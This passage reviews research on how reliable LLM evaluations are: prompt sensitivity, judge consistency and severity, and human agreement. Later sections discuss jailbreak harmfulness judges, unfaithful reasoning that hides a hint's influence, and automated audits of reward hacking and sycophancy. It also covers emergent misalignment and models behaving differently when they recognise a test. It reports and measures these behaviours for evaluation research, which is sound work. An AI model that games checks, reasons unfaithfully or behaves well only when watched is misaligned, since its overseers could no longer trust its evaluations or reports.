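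Changing an agent's instructions can shift its score much more than rerunning the same evaluation does. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) compares 16 combinations of system prompt, tool description and conversation history for each model. On a measure called ECC, the open model Gemma 4 26B averaged 0.973 over ten runs with its best combination and 0.829 with its worst, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.038. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.495 with its best combination and 0.034 with its worst, which scored close to zero in nine of ten runs. However, the combinations differ in content as well as wording, and comparing the best with the worst shows the largest gap among the 16.

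Smaller effects are easy to confuse with run-to-run variation. Zhou and colleagues compared a detailed prompt with a minimal one on 99 programming problems, too few to reliably detect a difference below about 5 points. Nukrai and colleagues translated the requests in EvoWeb into five languages and left the applications in English. Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.08 in Hindi, nearly six times its standard deviation between runs. GPT 5.6 Luna's score fell by the same amount in French, but that is less than twice its standard deviation, so the drop could easily be noise.

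## How far do LLM judges and human raters agree with themselves and with each other?

LLM judges usually agree more closely with their own earlier scores than with other judges or with people. A judge can repeat its scores almost exactly and still be far stricter than another judge on the same texts. People also disagree with one another, so a judge that disagrees with a human label is not necessarily wrong.

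### Whether a judge repeats its own score

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, a judge compares two chatbots' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. On SummaC, it decides whether a summary is factually consistent with the original article. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

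| Judge | MT-Bench | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their ratings well for coherence and factual consistency, but not for fluency.

These judges sampled their answers at random, which explains much of the variation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. In the paper's own tests at temperature 0, Qwen 3 8B, a smaller relative of the best judge in the table, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

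The evidence is weak for Haldar and Hockenmaier's warning that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. On SummaC, the three judges' accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, and none of these drops exceeded one standard deviation between runs.

LLM judges can give fairly repeatable scores with sampling on. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each with default settings. The ICC was 0.748 for a single score, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87, and 0.937 for the average of five scores.

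### Different judges, same outputs

Judges from different providers disagree more than random variation can explain. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 outputs on each criterion. Alpha was 0.68 for the factual correctness of answers to questions, just reaching the customary minimum for tentative conclusions. It was 0.55 for the factual correctness of summaries, 0.51 for faithfulness to the source and 0.42 for a measure of how far irrelevant material misleads a model.

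To measure random variation, the researchers had GPT-4o Mini repeat its scoring ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if every judge repeated its own scores perfectly.

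Some of the disagreement between judges comes from strictness. Among outputs with large disagreements, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest faithfulness score 90% of the time. It required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. But the judges also disagreed about which outputs were better. A uniform difference in strictness would leave the ranking of outputs unchanged, yet the judges agreed on rankings little better than on scores. For faithfulness, the average rank correlation between two judges was 0.55.

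### A bias that repetition cannot remove

The most detailed evidence on strictness comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored every essay three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows results for six of them.

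| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and strictest judges were 219 points apart, yet all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in scores does not affect correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not notice that Sonnet 4.6 scores essays 149 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick.

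The human scores came from essay-correction websites that give no details about their graders, so they are an uncertain standard for what counts as too strict. The gap between the judges does not depend on that standard. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 judges spanned 15 to 33% of the scale. The judges' standard deviation was also about 8 to 15 times as large, so their wider range is not only due to there being more of them. All 11 were stricter than the trained raters in all four sets of essays.

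Repeated scoring leaves such a bias in place because the bias is the same each time. The score that judge $j$ gives essay $i$ in run $r$ has four parts:

$$X_{ijr} = q_i + s_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $q_i$ is the score an average judge would give the essay, $s_j$ is the judge's severity, $d_{ij}$ is its particular reaction to this essay, and $e_{ijr}$ is random variation. After $k$ runs, the average is

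$$\bar X_{ij} = q_i + s_j + d_{ij} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} e_{ijr}$$

Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows. In the ENEM data, the variance was 4,048 for severity, 3,716 for the judges' reactions to particular essays and topics, and 1,877 for random variation. A single score from a randomly chosen judge therefore typically differs from the average judge's score by $\sqrt{9{,}641}$, or 98 points. Three runs reduce this to 92 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 88.

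Sampling temperature caused 38% to 100% of the random variation, depending on the judge. Lowering it to 0 makes scores more repeatable but leaves their bias almost unchanged, since no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points. Repeatability was not the main problem even at temperature 0.7, where nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring and the other three needed two.

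Severity matters most when a score has to pass a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Severity can also change when a provider updates a model. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched versions could mistake the change for a decline in its students' writing.

A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay and the wording of the grading instructions. Sunkavalli found that judges were harsher on better essays in two of the four English sets, with no such pattern in the third and harsher grading of worse essays in the fourth. Rewording the instructions changed the ranking of judges by severity slightly in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two orderings) and much more in English (0.56).

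Position bias can be just as repeatable, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5 points, although both had test-retest reliabilities of at least 0.95.

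### Testing a judge before comparing it with people

If a judge disagrees with people, it may be inconsistent, or it may consistently apply another standard. Choi and colleagues try to separate these explanations with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. Here the response takes the student's place, and each version of the judge's prompt acts as a question. The probability that a response receives a rating of at least $k$ is

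$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of response $j$, $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which prompt version $p$ gives a rating of $k$ or more half the time, and $a_p$ is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Suppose $a_p$ is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0. A response of quality 1 then has an 88% chance of receiving at least a 4. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%. The response has not changed, so the model attributes the drop to the prompt.

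The first phase uses no human ratings. It checks whether the ratings have a stable relationship to quality across prompt versions, using the CV described earlier, and it computes a marginal reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of estimated quality across responses, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty of each estimate. A judge passes if its CV is at most 0.10 and its $\rho$ is at least 0.7. The second phase then compares the judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings.

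None of the seven judges passed the first phase on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but its CV for coherence was 0.29. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated images, its $\rho$ was above 0.9 but its CV was 1.0 or higher, so the problem was its sensitivity to the prompt. In the second phase, the judges' quality estimates rose with the human ratings for summaries but often did not for images, which suggests that the judges and the people were evaluating different things in the images.

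Choi and colleagues interpret a low $\rho$ as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects that $\rho$, like the ICC, also falls when the responses are very similar. Zhu demonstrates this with a related statistic, KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the items wrong. Its KR-20 was 0.522, but the correct labels gave 0.523, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

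Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. GPT-4o's $\rho$ for the naturalness of dialogues was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The model and dialogues were the same, so the lower figure cannot mean that GPT-4o is unable to judge naturalness. As Zhu accepts, varying the prompt does reveal something about the judge, but measuring its error rate requires correct labels.

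### How far people agree

Human labels are often unreliable too, and this limits how well any judge can match them. If two sets of scores have reliabilities $r_J$ and $r_H$ and independent errors, their expected correlation cannot exceed

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_J\, r_H}$$

If human scores have a reliability of 0.49, even a perfectly repeatable judge that measures exactly what the raters are trying to measure can reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with those scores.

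Human raters disagree much more on some tasks than on others. At one extreme, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model from 0 to 100 in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. The correlation between two people averaged 0.967, unusually high for such a fine scale. The table compares agreement between people with the best LLM judge's agreement with people.

| Task | Statistic | Between people | Best judge with people |
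|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbot answers, MT-Bench (Haldar and Hockenmaier) | Alpha | 0.478 | 0.426 |
| Factual consistency of summaries, expert raters (Haldar and Hockenmaier) | Alpha | 0.798 | 0.726 |
| English essays, four sets (Sunkavalli) | Correlation | 0.62–0.77 | 0.51–0.69 |
| GPT-2 responses (Tiwari) | Correlation | 0.967 | 0.340 |

In the first three rows, the best judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, so much of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from the human labels. The human labels don't explain the shortfall for Tiwari's two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These judges gave exactly the same score three times in a row for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but their scores were on average 23 and 10 points higher than the human raters' scores.

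Unreliable labels also make good judges harder to tell from bad ones. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.489 on MT-Bench and 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so its agreement with human preferences poorly predicted how well it recognised correct answers.

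LLM judges look better on raw agreement than on kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If each answer won about half the time, correcting for chance would give a kappa of about 0.70. The 84.9% also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

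### When human disagreement is a difference of view

Disagreement between two people is an error if one of them misread the text or would answer differently on another day, and a difference of view if both would give the same answers again and can defend them. The most direct way to tell which it is is to have each person label the same items twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such data in the benchmarks they used and recommend collecting it.

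Comparing groups of raters gives indirect evidence of whether they disagree through random slips or because they apply different standards. In SummEval, a collection of 1,700 rated summaries, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 among crowdworkers and between 0.40 and 0.80 among experts, but never above 0.247 between the two groups. If the groups differed only through random slips, agreement between them should fall roughly between the levels within each group. The much lower figure suggests that they applied different standards. Those standards weren't necessarily both reasonable, since the crowdworkers may have misunderstood the task in the same way.

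Some disagreement disappears when raters look again. The SummEval experts' agreement, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.413 in their first round to 0.713 in their second, so much of their initial disagreement was not a settled difference of opinion. The disagreement among the mental-health experts described earlier is more clearly real.

When groups of raters really do have different standards, no single label is correct for everyone. A judge that matches the majority reproduces one group's standard, and its score doesn't measure how well it represents the others. The evaluator has to decide whose judgment the LLM should reproduce.

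A judge can also look more reliable than people on such tasks simply because it applies the same standard every time. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge and human annotators marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The judge's markings were far more consistent between runs than the annotators' were with each other. For the Hausa stories, the overlap between two of the judge's runs was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical markings. Its overlap with the human markings was 0.08 when passages had to match exactly and 0.20 with credit for partial matches.

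### Single responses and model averages

Agreement that is weak on single responses can be much stronger on averages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models to everyday prompts. Three LLM judges (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) scored the responses on five traits, each skipping models from its own provider, and 151 people rated 300 of the responses. The first two columns of numbers give the ICC for single responses, and the last gives the correlation between human and judge averages for the 25 models on those 300 responses.

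| Trait | Between people, single responses | Between judges, single responses | People with judges, model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution and refusal) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (originality and confidence) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity (unrequested detail) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Deference (withholding its own judgment) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

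The human reliability figures are for the average rating of the two or more people who rated each response, so one person's rating is even less reliable. The correlation between human raters and LLM judges ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness on single responses, and from 0.38 to 0.78 on ratings averaged by model.

The improvement occurs because the human average for each model combines a median of 37 ratings, so many individual errors cancel. When Contreras repeatedly split each model's human ratings into two halves, the estimated reliability of the full averages was still only between 0.31 and 0.62. Agreement on the 300 responses is also somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose them to include low, middle and high judge scores. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses, their correlation with the human averages was 0.51 across the five traits.

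These judges can therefore help show which models are more guarded overall, but their rating of a single response is much less dependable, especially for deference. Averaging over more responses would make their ratings more precise, but would not remove a bias that the judges share. For example, their verbosity ratings of the 25 models had a correlation of 0.87 with the average number of words per response, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, so the judges treat length as verbosity more than people do.

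## How reliable are measurements of harmfulness, reasoning faithfulness and misalignment?

Agreement on harmfulness, reasoning faithfulness and misalignment ranges from near chance to almost perfect, depending on which outputs the evaluator samples and how they define the property. The same judge can agree closely with people on one kind of output and miss most failures on another. A published rate of harmful or misaligned behaviour therefore depends on the measuring method as well as the model.

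### Harmfulness in outputs that a judge has already flagged

Refusals can change from one sample to the next, but LLM judges and people also disagree about the same output. Researchers often test a model's safeguards by sending prompts meant to get past them and having an LLM judge whether the outputs are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that succeed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and gathered outputs from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. By this standard 1,437 outputs were harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps its two percentages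 and prints 78%.)

The human labels seem dependable. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmfulness decisions. If those assignments had the same mix of labels as the whole set, kappa would be about 0.85.

The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Overall, three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the output. When the harmful requests were sent unaltered, HarmBench's own judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge on average.

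Some categories of harm were also harder to judge than others, and difficulty varied even more between individual requests. On the 41 requests the judges handled best, they averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 57% on all 100. But the researchers used the same labels to choose those 41 requests and to measure the improvement, so part of the improvement would probably disappear on new outputs.

A difference in strictness does not explain the low accuracy. A judge that ranked outputs as people do but drew the line between harmful and harmless in a different place would still have an AUC close to 1. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, depending on the type of attack.

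People labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so these figures are not overall accuracy rates. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. For example, a judge that labelled 900 plain refusals correctly but got only 55 of 100 harder outputs right would be 95.5% accurate on the whole set and 55% accurate on the harder outputs. Earlier studies, which found high agreement with people, and this study, which found almost none, could therefore both be right about the same judge.

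The filter probably also collected outputs that mislead judges in general, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the accuracy of the three judges above fell to between 17% and 30%. For some requests the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are correct. The study also cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the outputs it passed.

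### How false alarms change reported rates

Accuracy on flagged outputs matters because attack success rates are based on them. Evaluators usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any of its outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless outputs. The measured success rate therefore rises with the number of samples per request, even if the model never complies.

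To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. StrongREJECT's precision was 22% across the whole labelled set, which would reduce a reported success rate of 80% to about 17%.

The judge's precision differed between attack methods, so the correction also changed their ranking. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

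The correction is rough because it treats a request with ten flagged outputs the same as a request with one, even though ten flags make it more likely that at least one is correct. It also doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to catch problems by reading it. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, which in the studies below means that it acknowledges what influenced the answer.

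In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Across five types of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young's paper on classifiers, introduced earlier, compared ways of deciding whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

One classifier was a pipeline that searched the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". If it found none, three LLMs voted on whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The pipeline labelled 82.6% of the cases faithful. The other classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and labelled 69.7% faithful.

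| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Data attached to the question (metadata) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Details of how the answer will be graded (grader) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

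The sycophancy hints show how the two definitions differ. Suppose the reasoning mentions that a professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and arrives at B. The pipeline detects the mention of the professor and labels the case faithful. Sonnet tends to classify the analysis as independent of the professor's opinion and labels the case unfaithful. For this type of hint, the pipeline labeled 883 cases faithful that Sonnet labeled unfaithful, and the reverse happened in two cases.

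The pipeline called 97% of these cases faithful, while Sonnet called 54% faithful. With those rates, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, even if the pipeline had accepted every case that Sonnet accepted. The actual kappa was 0.060, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from Sonnet's stricter standard rather than from random mistakes, which would be less one-sided.

For consistency hints, by contrast, the overall rates would have allowed a kappa of up to 0.40, but it was only 0.11, so the classifiers also disagreed about which cases were the clearest. For grader hints, the overall rates were within three points of each other, yet the classifiers gave opposite labels in 19% of cases.

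The better definition depends on the purpose. A mention of the hint is enough for someone checking whether a suspicious hint was present, but finding out whether the stated reasons are the real ones requires the stricter standard. In the professor example, the model changed its answer after seeing the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably misleading, even though the text mentions the professor.

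The choice of classifier also changes comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 according to the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh according to Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

Studies also differ in which text they examine. In *Lie to Me*, Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of cases in the models' thinking but only 28.6% in their answers. That gap is much larger than the 13 points between the two classifiers. An earlier study reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's classifiers gave 94.8% and 74.8%. The prompts and model versions differed too, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the model changed.

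Young had no human labels, so the data cannot show which classifier is closer to a careful reader's judgment. Young also ran each model with a single seed, so the data do not show how much the rates would vary if the models answered again.

### Automated audits for misalignment

Misaligned behaviour may appear only in unusual situations, which evaluators have to create. Petri, an open-source tool, automates this with three kinds of model. The auditor receives a description of a behaviour, invents a scenario that might provoke it, and plays the user and the computer systems in that scenario. The target, which is the model under test, responds as it would to a real user. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, usually from 1 to 10.

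In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit coding agents for harmful compliance (following harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary tasks), reward hacking (making a project's checks report success without doing the work) and sycophancy (endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user). Each auditor had 60 turns, and a panel of three LLM judges scored every transcript.

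Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. The last two pass the customary minimum for tentative conclusions (0.667), but none reaches 0.800. Much of the disagreement came from MiniMax M2.5, whose rankings of the transcripts had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.73 with those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The correlations between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were 0.88 to 0.92.

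These alphas cover only the last step of an audit, the scoring, because all three judges read the same transcripts. When an evaluator repeats the whole audit, the auditor creates a new scenario and the conversation changes. With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target, the average reward-hacking score over 20 audits was 4.78, with a 95% interval from 3.65 to 5.90. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between single audits. Two audits with identical instructions would differ by about 3 points on average, on a scale that spans 9 points.

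The material the auditor received had an even larger effect. Slater and colleagues gave some auditors an open-source codebase for inspiration, and gave others transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced that benchmark. The table shows average reward-hacking scores, almost all from 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
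|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

In the second row, Grok 4.5's score rose from 1.70 to 6.12 although the target was the same. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, so most of it can't be explained by the transcripts revealing Grok's weaknesses to the auditor. The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The auditors probably used this idea to build more tempting scenarios. When they worked from another research team's description of reward hacking, adding the transcripts had no clear effect.

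The judges may have scored Grok accurately both times, since it may have cheated more often in the new scenarios. But both scores, 1.70 and 6.12, depend on the test conditions as well as on Grok. If a company added one paragraph to its auditor's instructions between two model releases, it could mistake the effect of the paragraph for a change in the model.

The choice of auditor also affects the score. Without extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.70 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.78 when a copy of itself did. The ranking of two targets can also depend on the set-up. DeepSeek was more sycophantic than Grok in five of the six combinations of auditor and material. In the sixth, with GPT-5.6 Sol and the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.10 and Grok scored 5.00, but with 20 audits each, this reversal could be chance.

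Safety filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from running the harmful-compliance audits unless it had the codebase, so the researchers excluded its audits from their analysis of harmful compliance.

### Why agreement was higher in a study of emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model that has seen a narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly on unrelated topics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight examples of reckless financial or sports advice in a prompt and then asked a general set of questions. About 31% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses were misaligned when the advice appeared as earlier answers for the model to continue from, compared with fewer than 1% when the same advice appeared in documents for it to consult.

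The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed closely with two human annotators on 320 responses. Its kappa with their final labels was 0.871, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.924.

Easy cases explain very little of the agreement between the judge and the human raters. Half the sample came from the document condition, where almost every response was harmless and easy to label. Without those responses, kappa calculated from the published counts is still about 0.86.

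The type of decision is a more likely reason. Each annotator read one answer to one question and made a yes-or-no decision. An answer counted as misaligned only if the judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment, which leaves out mild problems. The bad answers also tended to be flagrant. For example, the model advised a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off existing social support. A Petri judge has to decide how strongly a behaviour appears over a long transcript, and alpha counts differences of degree as disagreement. The 0.871 and Petri's 0.63 to 0.75 therefore reflect differences in task difficulty as well as in the statistics used.

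Agreement was lower on harder outputs. Liu and colleagues had one person label 80 more responses from experiments in which prompts told the model to continue the harmful pattern or a system message warned against it. The person labeled 34 responses as misaligned. The judge flagged 14 of those and no others. These counts give a kappa of about 0.45.

The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, so the judge's miss rate is higher than it would be in a random sample. They chose ten of the responses because the judge had narrowly passed them or excluded them as incoherent, but those ten can account for at most half of the 20 misses. In one group of 11 Gemini responses, the human rater considered all of them misaligned and the judge only two. Only one person rated the responses, so some of the gap could also come from that person's standard for misalignment.

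Both checks used the same judge and scoring rule. A kappa from one experimental condition is therefore weak evidence about the kappa in another, especially if the evaluator wants to compare the two conditions. Here the judge missed failures mainly where the prompts were most effective, so the reported effects were too small.

### Judging safety research

Some AI companies hope to automate part of their safety research, which would require models to recognise good research ideas. No program can check such judgments, and experts often disagree about them.

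In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one other rater. To measure agreement, the team checked whether a rater's preference between two proposals matched those of the two raters who were not in that rater's discussion.

Before the discussions, preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not help overall, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose only among judgments that raters reported strong confidence in, from 59% to 68%. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points. When Baig and colleagues also required the proposals to be at least two points apart on the five-point scale, agreement reached about 80%.

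The benchmark has 92 such pairs. Its human accuracy of 77% is an estimate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew one score for each proposal from the remaining raters and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures measure how well experts agree on clear cases, not on research proposals in general.

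A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might have produced more agreement, but nobody has tested this.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark cannot rank most of the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

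The models showed signs of inconsistency and of using a different standard from the experts. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although raters were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

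### When a model recognises the test

Most of the variation so far comes from the evaluator's side, but the model's response to being tested is another source. When a model detects that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently than it would with real users.

Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its runs as tests. It misbehaves at rate $r_T$ in those runs and at rate $r_U$ in the others. The measured rate is then

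$$r = q\,r_T + (1-q)\,r_U$$

If a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test ($r_T$) and 10% of the time when it takes the user to be real ($r_U$), a test that it recognises 20% of the time gives a misbehaviour rate of 8.2%, and one that it recognises 80% of the time gives 2.8%. Switching from the first test to the second would cut the measured rate by two thirds, although the model would behave the same as before with users it took to be real. The same false improvement would appear if the test stayed the same and a new version of the model became better at recognising it.

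This error, like a judge's severity, stays the same however many times an evaluator repeats the test. Making the scenario more or less realistic can change $q$ and therefore the score, so two versions of the same evaluation can disagree even without sampling error.

Evaluations can also overstate misbehavior. Slater and colleagues suggest that a model may regard an artificial scenario as more permissive and use shortcuts it would avoid in real work. Some of their results fit this idea. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, the codebase raised the judges' average realism rating from 6.25 to 7.48 with Grok as the target and from 6.78 to 8.27 with DeepSeek as the target, and reward hacking fell sharply in both cases. But reward hacking may instead have fallen because the codebase limited the auditor's choice of scenarios. The judges also agreed poorly about realism (an alpha of 0.15 or less), probably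 because most ratings were close together.

Evaluators usually rely on what a model writes to judge whether it recognised an audit, and the judges in Slater and colleagues' study gave most transcripts the lowest possible score for recognition. Either the targets seldom recognised the audits or they recognised them without saying so. The judges could not tell which, just as a classifier of written reasoning cannot detect an influence that the model never mentions.

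OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

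## What raises reliability, and what does it cost?

Averaging repeated measurements raises reliability, but it reduces only the errors that differ between repetitions. Repeating the wrong part of an evaluation can therefore multiply its cost for almost no gain. The best remedy depends on the source of the error, and better scoring instructions sometimes help more than many extra runs.

### Averaging independent errors

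Suppose half the variance in a judge's scores comes from real differences between responses and half from random error, so a single score has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging $K$ scores of each response keeps the real differences and divides the error variance by $K$. The result is the Spearman-Brown formula, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one score:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With nine scores, this gives 4.5 / 5, or 0.9. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore takes nine comparable repetitions, and reaching 0.95 takes 19.

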